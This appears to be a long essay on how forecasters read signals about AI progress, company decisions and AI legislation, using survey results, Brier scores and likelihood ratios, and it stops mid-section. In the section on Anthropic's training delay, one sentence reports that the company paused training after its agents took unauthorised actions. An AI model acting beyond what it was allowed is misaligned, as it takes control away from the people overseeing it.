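Respondents thought that companies' motives would push up scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses 500 real software problems. Several argued that companies were optimising their models for this test because it featured prominently in their announcements. (Anthropic often listed it first.) Others argued that programming suited the new reasoning models, or that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. The median forecast was 88%, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

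Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. But 88% seems to have been ambitious, because a single model would have had to solve slightly more of the problems than all the models Epoch had run on the test, which had solved 87% between them.

Both stories started from a real incentive, but an incentive shows only the direction in which a score should move. A forecaster who knew that companies wanted high scores on SWE-bench Verified still couldn't tell whether that incentive would add five points or 25. Estimating the size of the effect requires other evidence, such as how fast scores rose on earlier tests that companies cared about.

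General optimism about AI may explain some of the forecasts better than either story does. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff who took part made particularly good forecasts for Cybench compared with other respondents. One of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, because they overestimated progress. People who expect fast progress everywhere will look perceptive on the tests where progress is fastest, whatever they believe about disclosure.

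Companies also influenced the survey through the numbers they published. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, but o3's highest score in Epoch AI's own tests, which decided the question, was closer to 19%. OpenAI got its 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified by giving o3 five attempts at each problem and keeping the best, and Binksmith and colleagues did not accept that score as valid. A forecaster who extrapolates from a company's own result should check that the same rules will apply when the question is resolved.

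### Risk levels that the company defines

Four of the questions depended on OpenAI even more directly. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories under its Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy for tracking severe risks. AI Digest asked, for each category, whether OpenAI would report a higher level by the end of 2025.

The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and it did. Respondents may again have overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report bad news, but that would have lowered their forecasts in all four categories. Epoch AI puts more weight on what respondents expected about biological threats. A model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningful help in creating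 a known one. Many respondents argued that truly new threats would be hard for a model, and they seem to have been right, but they had not expected models to help novices so much.

A condition that can be met in either of two ways is at least as probable as the likelier one. Someone who puts the new threat at 10% and the help for novices at 40% must put the high level at 40% or more. Respondents who focused on the more dramatic route could therefore argue well and still forecast too low.

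In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework with a version that had three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. As a result, the question to which the median respondent had given 40% could no longer be answered.

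The other questions could still be resolved partly because of good timing. OpenAI had reported medium levels for cybersecurity and autonomy before it changed the framework, so AI Digest could mark both as "yes". If the new version had come out in January, both might have lapsed too. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the weapons question ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked the risk differently. The final results count it as a "yes" because the later model GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the original standard.

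This decision changes how good the forecasts look. The median forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.12, an average of 0.14, which is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. The 30% forecast scores 0.49, and including it raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50%. The company's choice of categories determined which average could be calculated, but with so few questions, neither reveals much about the respondents' skill.

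A forecaster can deal with some of this by splitting the question. If there is a 70% chance that OpenAI will keep a category until December, and a 40% chance that it will report a high level in it if it does, then the chance of a "yes" is 28% and the chance that the question lapses is 30%. Forecasters often give the 40% as if it were the answer to the whole question. It also helps to agree in advance on what happens if a category changes, or to ask about something outsiders can measure.

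Lapsed questions can distort a forecasting record as well as shrink it. If a company tends to drop categories when its models are about to reach an embarrassing level, the remaining questions will make rises look rarer than they would have been. OpenAI's removal of persuasion would fit this pattern, but it would fit equally well with a decision that persuasion belonged in a different policy, and nothing in the survey shows which explanation is right.

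### How far to trust the explanations

This evidence is weak mainly because few respondents explained their forecasts. There were 33 explanations from 317 forecasters for revenue and only a few dozen from 345 for Cybench, and the people who gave them may not be representative. Epoch AI also read the explanations after it knew the outcomes, and it presents its account of Cybench as a guess. The claim that respondents forecast too low because they expected secrecy is itself a causal story based on a few clues. The respondents who gave no explanation might have forecast 62% for many other reasons, including the outdated 35% figure.

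The first check would be to compare the Cybench forecasts of people who mentioned secrecy with those of people who gave other reasons. If the secrecy group's median was 50% and the others' was 65%, the secrecy story could have lowered the first group's forecasts. But that group might expect slow progress in general, so the check would also need to compare the two groups' forecasts for a test like OSWorld, where secrecy hardly matters. A gap that appeared only on Cybench would be much better evidence that the story affected the forecasts.

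An experiment would be better still. The organisers could ask a random half of the respondents for the best score anyone will publish, and the other half for the score the best model would get if an independent laboratory tested it. If expected secrecy lowers forecasts, the first group should give lower numbers than the second on Cybench and about the same on OSWorld. Whoever sorts the written reasons should do so before the results are known. AI Digest has also collected forecasts for 2026, so there is still time to sort the reasons for those before the end of the year.

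### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

Outsiders can sometimes check a story when the people involved later explain what happened. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. Five days later, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board to warn of a powerful discovery. Some staff connected the discovery with a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter and described it as one of several factors in the dismissal. The Verge quickly reported a denial that the board had received such a letter.

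The rumour spread widely, probably because a secret breakthrough would explain both why the board had acted so suddenly and why it would not give its reasons.

The later first-hand accounts are about trust. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board over a research paper. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for other directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Neither gave a breakthrough as the reason. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI also found a breakdown in trust, and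 ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause.

Altman's supporters dispute Toner and Sutskever's view of him, and both had their own conduct to defend. That motive makes their silence about a breakthrough more informative, because people had ridiculed the directors for months and a dangerous discovery would have been a far better excuse than an undisclosed startup fund. Their silence makes the rumour considerably less likely, although confidentiality might have kept them quiet.

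Part of the rumour seems to have been true. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Q* project had continued under another name. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Someone who believed the rumour could have been right about OpenAI's progress on reasoning but still mistaken in thinking it was why Altman lost his job.

Knowing the board's motive was not much help in forecasting whether Altman would come back, the most urgent question that weekend. A forecaster would have done better to ask who had the power to reverse the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him.

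### Anthropic's delayed training run

No such accounts exist yet for the delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym's post quotes Amodei describing this security as protection for the model's weights, the files needed to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that he was prepared to postpone the run further.

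The company's explanation has some support. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other work. In September, Amodei argued publicly for slower progress, and Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training after its agents took unauthorised actions (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorised actions*, 2026). Amodei denies that an incident caused the new delay, but the earlier incidents could still have persuaded the company to raise its standards.

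A second possible explanation is the routine gap between training runs, but the staff transfers make this less likely if they are as large as Anthropic claims.

Anthropic may also be short of computing power. Patience, an industry analyst, cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. One of Anthropic's suppliers had missed a deadline, and another still had to find financing. Postponing a huge training run would free chips for customers. But nothing public connects these problems to this run, and some of the transferred employees had worked on inference, the running of finished models. A company short of computing power would normally keep those people there, because they help it serve more customers with the same chips.

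Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before the announcement and rose about 8% in early trading on the day. But the essay also contained a plan for legislation and a new waiting period before Anthropic uses its latest models for research, so the rise cannot be credited to the delay alone. The rise also does not show that Anthropic was trying to raise its share price.

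Investors may already have known about the delay. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, to protect it from theft. The prospectus did not identify the model or date the delay, so this may or may not be the same delay. If it is, Anthropic made the decision well before its shares began trading. That would weaken any story in which it invented the delay to rescue a falling share price, but it would not weaken a story in which it wanted to look responsible before the sale.

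A prospectus also differs from an essay as evidence because US law makes companies liable for material misstatements in it, which gives Anthropic a strong reason not to invent a delay. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives, since lawyers encourage companies to warn about anything that might hurt the business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes one such warning, that safety measures might slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

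Politics could explain the timing. Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as evidence that it believes in the laws he proposes, and a new Congress begins in January. This is a good explanation for why Anthropic announced the delay at the end of November, but a weaker one for the delay itself, since the company could have delayed without telling anyone.

Finally, Anthropic may have wanted this precaution for a long time and accepted the delay once it would no longer lose much ground to rivals. One commenter on LessWrong argued that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems in the autumn, and that Chinese companies were falling behind. This explanation is compatible with the company's own, but it implies that the precaution will end if rivals catch up.

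How much the delay reveals depends on how far it set Anthropic back, which is disputed. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both can be right, since a model can arrive six weeks late while the underlying research is delayed much less. But if Lifland's estimate is roughly correct, a company that mainly wanted to look careful could also have accepted the delay, so it is only modest evidence of sincerity.

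Anthropic's past statements were a poor guide to whether it would slow down. On 28 October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators. Within five weeks, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down on its own. Mowshowitz gave no probability, so this does not count as a surprise in the strict sense, and he had noticed that the prospectus played down the company's willingness to pay for safety.

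Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the public evidence is not enough to pick one. More evidence may arrive soon. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could confirm the staff transfers, and the company's first quarterly report as a public company should show how much of its promised computing capacity is in service. A January start would do little to narrow down the explanations, because it fits nearly all of them. Another delay would be more informative, especially if Anthropic had plenty of chips by then.

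## Stories about capability jumps and limits

A late or disappointing model can also start a story about the technology itself. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from their largest new models. The article, which NDTV also ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, relied on unnamed people who knew the projects. OpenAI had finished a first round of training on its Orion model, which looked like a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had stopped describing Claude 3.5 Opus as "coming soon" on parts of its website.

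There was also a plausible cause. The companies had been relying on *scaling laws*, the observed pattern that models improve steadily as developers make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power, but they were running short of good new text to train on. Many commentators concluded that AI had hit a wall. On 26 November, Sparks (2024) described in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* mounting evidence that exponential AI growth might be coming to an end.

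OpenAI announced o3 the next month. The best reported score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that by the end of 2024, o3 had already beaten the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered the AI Digest survey before the announcement. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3 scored lower, but still several times the previous best.

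Bloomberg's sources seem to have been right about the largest models. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. About a year later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that no leading company had yet carried out a substantially larger training run. The mistake was to infer that progress as a whole would slow. Like o1, o3 reasoned at length before answering, which improves results by using more computing power on each question. This method was already public. Bloomberg's article mentioned o1, and on 13 November the business professor Ethan Mollick objected, in a post that DevX reproduced, that companies had barely begun to exploit the method.

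Suppose a forecaster in October 2024 gave a 30% chance that progress would slow sharply over the next year. The chance of Orion being weak was, say, 90% if progress was about to slow and 60% if it was not, since companies could improve their models in other ways. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the forecast from 30% to 39%, so there is reason for some concern about a slowdown, though it is still less likely than not.

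The story persisted after o3. In February 2025, a commentary in Fortune (2025) still presented remarks from the previous autumn as signs that pure scaling of data and compute was hitting a wall. The claim was defensible for pure scaling, but it was a poor guide to what the next models would be able to do.

### What forecasters expected

Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities generally by 2030, and many readers accused Todd of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most, including Todd's own, had predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

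Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a group of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The institute also questions members of the public and about 60 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments. Todd joined in August 2025. These are some of the forecasts that Todd reviewed:

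| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro: competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

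Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more by then. Murphy and colleagues also report that the average expert saw a 28% chance of progress levelling off near where it stood in 2025.

The panel was too cautious about longer tasks as well. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert. A model's 80% *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete four times out of five. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

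On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Todd dates this to April, the month Anthropic announced the model.) This one model accounted for most of the progress that the panel expected in the rest of the year. The forecasters could have known that a much stronger model existed, but the 1.5-hour figure in the question did not include it. Todd had forecast six hours.

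Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### Hard problems and new ideas

The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved another, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds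 of other open problems.

Todd had put the chance of a Millennium solution by December 2027 at 7%, partly because of an assumed gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Many on the panel assumed the same gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those with low forecasts often wrote that these problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs. One mathematician pointed out that olympiad problems take gifted teenagers an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a career.

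This was a reasonable argument, but it assumes both that the problem requires new ideas and that AI cannot produce them before the deadline. A forecaster who is 70% sure of the first assumption, and 70% sure of the second if the first is true, should be only 49% sure that the obstacle will hold. The conjunction rule applies to stories about why something cannot happen just as it does to stories about how it will. We can't tell from the 2026 proofs which assumption failed, because AI may have produced new ideas or existing ones may have been enough.

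Forecasters who gave high probabilities often relied on a single clue. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, says in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this statement influenced him most. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the panel's median. Mayland was right to take the claim seriously, although the apparent solution came from a different company and a couple of months later than Hassabis had suggested.

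For 2027, however, Mayland gave only 2%. He had read the institute's rules, which require at least two years to pass after a solution is published. A proof from September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028, so the panel's question for 2027 should resolve as "no". Mayland's 2% would then have a Brier score of 0.0004. Todd calls the 7% "woefully off", but its score of 0.005 would also be excellent. Even the 2030 question might resolve as "no", since the institute took more than seven years to recognise the only earlier solution. These scores will reflect how carefully people read the rules more than how well they understood AI.

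### Percentage points and doublings

Todd also misjudged how quickly a low score can rise. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Someone thinking in percentage points would equate the rise from 2% to 4% with one from 10% to 12%.

Suppose the best score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in six months. If it keeps gaining two points every six months, it will reach 8% after another year and 12% after two. If it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 16% after one year and 64% after two. Both forecasts fit the first two scores equally well, but they differ by 52 points after two years.

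The score can't keep doubling, because six months after reaching 64% it would be 128%. A common solution is to assume that the odds of solving a problem double instead. A score of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, and four doublings bring these to 16 to 24, or 40%. Further doublings bring the score closer to 100% without ever reaching it.

How large o3's advance on FrontierMath looks depends heavily on the scale. Scores on the test have risen from 2% to 94%, and o3's reported 24% covered about a quarter of that distance in percentage points, nearly two thirds on a logarithmic scale, and about two fifths in log-odds. Scores on a new test may not follow any of these scales, so it makes sense to check which one fitted earlier tests before choosing.

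Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026, just eight points above the score OpenAI had announced for o3 at the end of 2024. The AI Digest respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025.

### When past rates stop applying

Todd also attributes the low forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower trend. Todd often picked a number about halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one.

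Expecting a return to the older trend is often sensible, because an unusually good run is usually partly luck. Here, though, companies had found a new way to improve their models and could keep using it. Choosing the midpoint also hides what the forecaster believes. Suppose the old trend leads to a score of 20% and the new one to 60%, and both seem equally likely. Forecasting 40% gives the lowest expected squared error, but it will be 20 points off either way, and a narrow range around 40% will almost certainly miss the result. It is better to give a probability for each outcome.

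Superforecasters had made larger errors in an earlier tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and included questions on AI's progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened on four AI tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
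|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The written explanations from the 2025 panel give some idea of how the superforecasters reasoned, which can't be inferred from these figures. Many people with low forecasts for the Millennium problems noted that mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution in the next five years is about 18%. Mayland preferred to count from when the problems first appeared, on average roughly 100 years ago by his estimate. At his rate of one solution in 700 problem-years, the chance that at least one of the remaining six will be solved in five years is about 4%.

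Both calculations assume that the yearly chance of a solution stays the same. That may be reasonable while human mathematicians do all the work, but it fails if AI keeps getting better at mathematics. The past rate can then seem well supported until shortly before it becomes useless for forecasting. As an invented example, suppose the chance is 4% in the first year and doubles every year, to 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. The chance of at least one solution in five years is then 82%, even though the first year's chance matches the old rate.

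Across the 38 questions that had resolved in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, but the results do not show that forecasters should ignore the past. For AI, a forecaster can still use the past by extending a rate of improvement instead of counting how often something has happened. Todd's difficulty remains, however, because there may be two trends to choose from.

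The superforecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts, who had done better on AI, were further off at 0.60 million. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology in their own field.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, measured on a ten-level scale. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

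### A detailed scenario that did fairly well

AI 2027 has come closer to the actual pace of AI than many cautious forecasts, even though its story might seem to have too many details. It describes, step by step, how AI that automates programming speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence by the end of 2027.

AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote the scenario, graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in early 2026. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, six months after publication, so progress was about a third of the predicted pace.

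The average of the 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. But seven of them were about computing power, where the scenario had done well. AI Futures Project thought this gave one subject too much weight, so it grouped the predictions by category and combined the categories instead. That gave a range of 58% to 66%, which it summarised as roughly 65%. At that pace, something the scenario places a year away would take about 18 months.

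Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to project future dates. This ten-point rise does not necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because the update removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Removing the benchmark predictions probably raised the estimate, since the scenario had expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. The computing predictions had mostly been on pace, so removing them probably lowered it. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from progress without regrading the same set of predictions.

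The conjunction rule still holds, because this kind of grading gives partial credit. A scenario can be wrong about many events and still score 75% if the trends it predicted move at three quarters of the expected speed. This scenario was wrong about some events. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and the leading American companies were at most about two months apart at the end of 2025, while the scenario had given its leader a lead of three to nine months. Its writers thought most of their descriptions of 2025 had held up, though they admit that some were easy to get right because they were already true.

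AI 2027's central causal claim is that AI will speed up AI research. Of the scenario's main measures of progress, this speed-up was the furthest behind the predicted pace. The AI 2027 team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the story began. A randomised trial by METR had found that open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although Anthropic's staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. AI 2027's good grade therefore seems to owe more to its trend lines than to the mechanism that makes the story compelling.

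Todd notes that the scenario showed the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for AI that outperforms the best human programmers, while the scenario has it in 2027.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much worse result for AI 2027 by comparing the scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks that their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the tasks in AI 2027 are 111 times as long as those AI handles at OpenAI, and 114 times as long as those at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores and METR's measurements are also too high, by factors of 33 and 41. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than a test. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.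 Still, the comparison makes it quite possible that forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated what high scores mean for real work.

Acceleration stories have also led forecasters to overreact when progress looked merely normal. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports a shift towards later dates, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress its author had considered plausible. AI Futures Project also pushed its forecasts to later dates that year. By contrast, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes how a METR researcher's 14 January forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative a month later.

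### Which forecasts get scored

Anyone reviewing old forecasts has to choose which to include. Todd looked mainly at forecasts by panels and Todd's own predictions, and concluded that people had underestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September, only one of the five it had settled had come true. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

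These reviews mostly agree on the facts. Todd also found company leaders too optimistic, and suggests that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. A reviewer measuring the pace of progress will consider that a small error, but one checking deadlines will count most of those promises as failures.

The date of a review also affects which errors it finds. The forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 is already clearly too low, but a forecast for 2030 that is too high usually can't be proven wrong until that year. A 2026 review of long-range forecasts will therefore find the underestimates first. Bold claims with short deadlines skew a review the other way, because they fail early and visibly.

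Tournaments offer better evidence because the organisers choose the questions in advance. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, and an Open Philanthropy analysis found the same in an earlier AI tournament that offered prize money. These results are still less conclusive than they look. If the four AI outcomes from 2022 had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the outcomes were closely related because better language models raised all four scores, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake that was counted four times.

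## Reading signals about AI laws and government decisions

Governments can decide whether anyone gets to use a new model, as Fable 5's customers learned in June 2026. They do this mainly by passing laws and making executive decisions, and forecasters should read the signals for each differently.

A bill has to get through a series of public stages to become law. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of getting out of committee, a 50% chance of passing the first chamber if it does, a 40% chance of passing the second chamber after that, and an 80% chance of being signed if it gets that far. The conjunction rule applies here too, so the bill's chance of becoming law is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 9.6%.

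Each time the bill clears a stage, the forecaster divides the forecast by the probability assigned to that stage. Getting out of committee raises the forecast from 9.6% to 16%, less than headlines about momentum might suggest. Passing the first chamber raises it to 32%, and passing the second raises it to 80%. A vote that everyone expected barely changes the forecast. A vote can also change the probabilities of later stages, for instance if a committee that looked divided turns out to be unanimous.

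The 9.6% applies only to this bill. Lawmakers can copy its text into another bill, and a president can pursue the same aim by executive order, so the policy has a better chance than the bill does.

An executive decision may need only one signature, and officials can prepare it in private, so silence is much weaker evidence against an executive decision than against a bill. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of becoming law this year, and June arrives without a committee vote. If 5% of the bills that eventually pass and 70% of those that fail have had no vote by then, the likelihood ratio is 1/14 and the forecast drops to 0.8%. Now suppose a ministry has a 10% chance of restricting an AI model next month. If outsiders hear nothing beforehand in 80% of the cases where a ministry acts and 95% of the cases where it does not, a month of silence lowers the forecast only to 8.6%.

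### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on a model to publish and follow a safety plan. The only stage left was a decision by Governor Gavin Newsom, who had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill. If he did neither, it would become law.

In an online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant cited a 15% base rate for vetoes and asked what evidence supported a higher figure. Others answered with stories about Newsom, saying that he wanted to be president and so would care about support from technology companies and about national Democratic leaders such as Nancy Pelosi, who opposed the bill.

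On 20 September, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, showed a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of neither. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The 77% forecast has a Brier score of 0.05, while a forecaster who had stayed at a 15% chance of a veto would have scored 0.72.

Moving from 15% to 77% takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 19, which is a lot to base on guesses about a politician's ambitions. But 15% was probably too low a starting point, since it includes many bills that nobody powerful opposed. Bills that large companies and party leaders oppose are presumably vetoed more often, and that higher rate already takes the opposition into account.

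The comparison set also has to consist of bills at the same stage. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 AI bills in 45 states that year, of which 90 had become law. That 13% rate might suit a newly introduced bill, but SB 1047 had already passed the stages where most bills fail.

The veto does not confirm the stories about Newsom. In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reproduced with commentary, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. He would hardly have admitted to thinking about the presidency, so the message is about equally likely whether he was or not. He also signed 18 AI bills that year, so he was not against AI laws in general.

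### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. Republicans controlled both chambers and were determined to pass the bill, so the ban seemed likely to pass too. On 27 June, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warned in *Congress Shouldn't Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) that the Senate was "swiftly moving toward the passage" of the ban. Four days later, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill (The Markup, 2025).

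The budget bill became law that week, as in the story, but the ban also had to stay in the bill to become law. If a forecaster had given the bill a 95% chance of passing and the ban a 60% chance of surviving inside it, the ban's chance of becoming law would have been 57%.

There were also public signs that the ban might not pass. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but its Byrd rule limits such a bill to budget matters. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition for states to receive federal broadband money. In June, MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) described growing opposition and said passage was not guaranteed.

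On 30 June, Cruz announced a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the ban. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected that the exemptions would still leave many state laws unenforceable. The deal fell apart within a day. The compromise was a sign that the sponsors might be short of votes, because sponsors who already have enough have little need to make concessions so late. But a forecaster could also have taken it to mean that the last obstacle was gone.

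A trader on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) bet against the provision because passing it would mean overriding the Byrd rule and effectively ending the filibuster. The trader won the bet, but for a different reason. According to The Markup, the vote against the provision followed objections from a handful of Republicans about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

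Calling the result a surprise requires a dated probability from before the vote, and the Brennan Center's warning is not one. The margin can't replace that probability, because senators often join the winning side once they can see that a measure is lost.

On 11 December 2025, Trump revived the policy through an executive order that let the Attorney General sue states over their AI laws. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) notes that the order also revived funding conditions similar to those Congress had dropped. A forecaster could therefore have been right that the administration would act against state AI laws in 2025 but wrong that Congress would pass the moratorium.

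### From a voluntary order to a ban

On 4 May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to have a government group review AI models before release. The White House called such reports speculation. Two days later, presidential adviser Kevin Hassett compared the plan to the drug approval process and said an order might come within two weeks.

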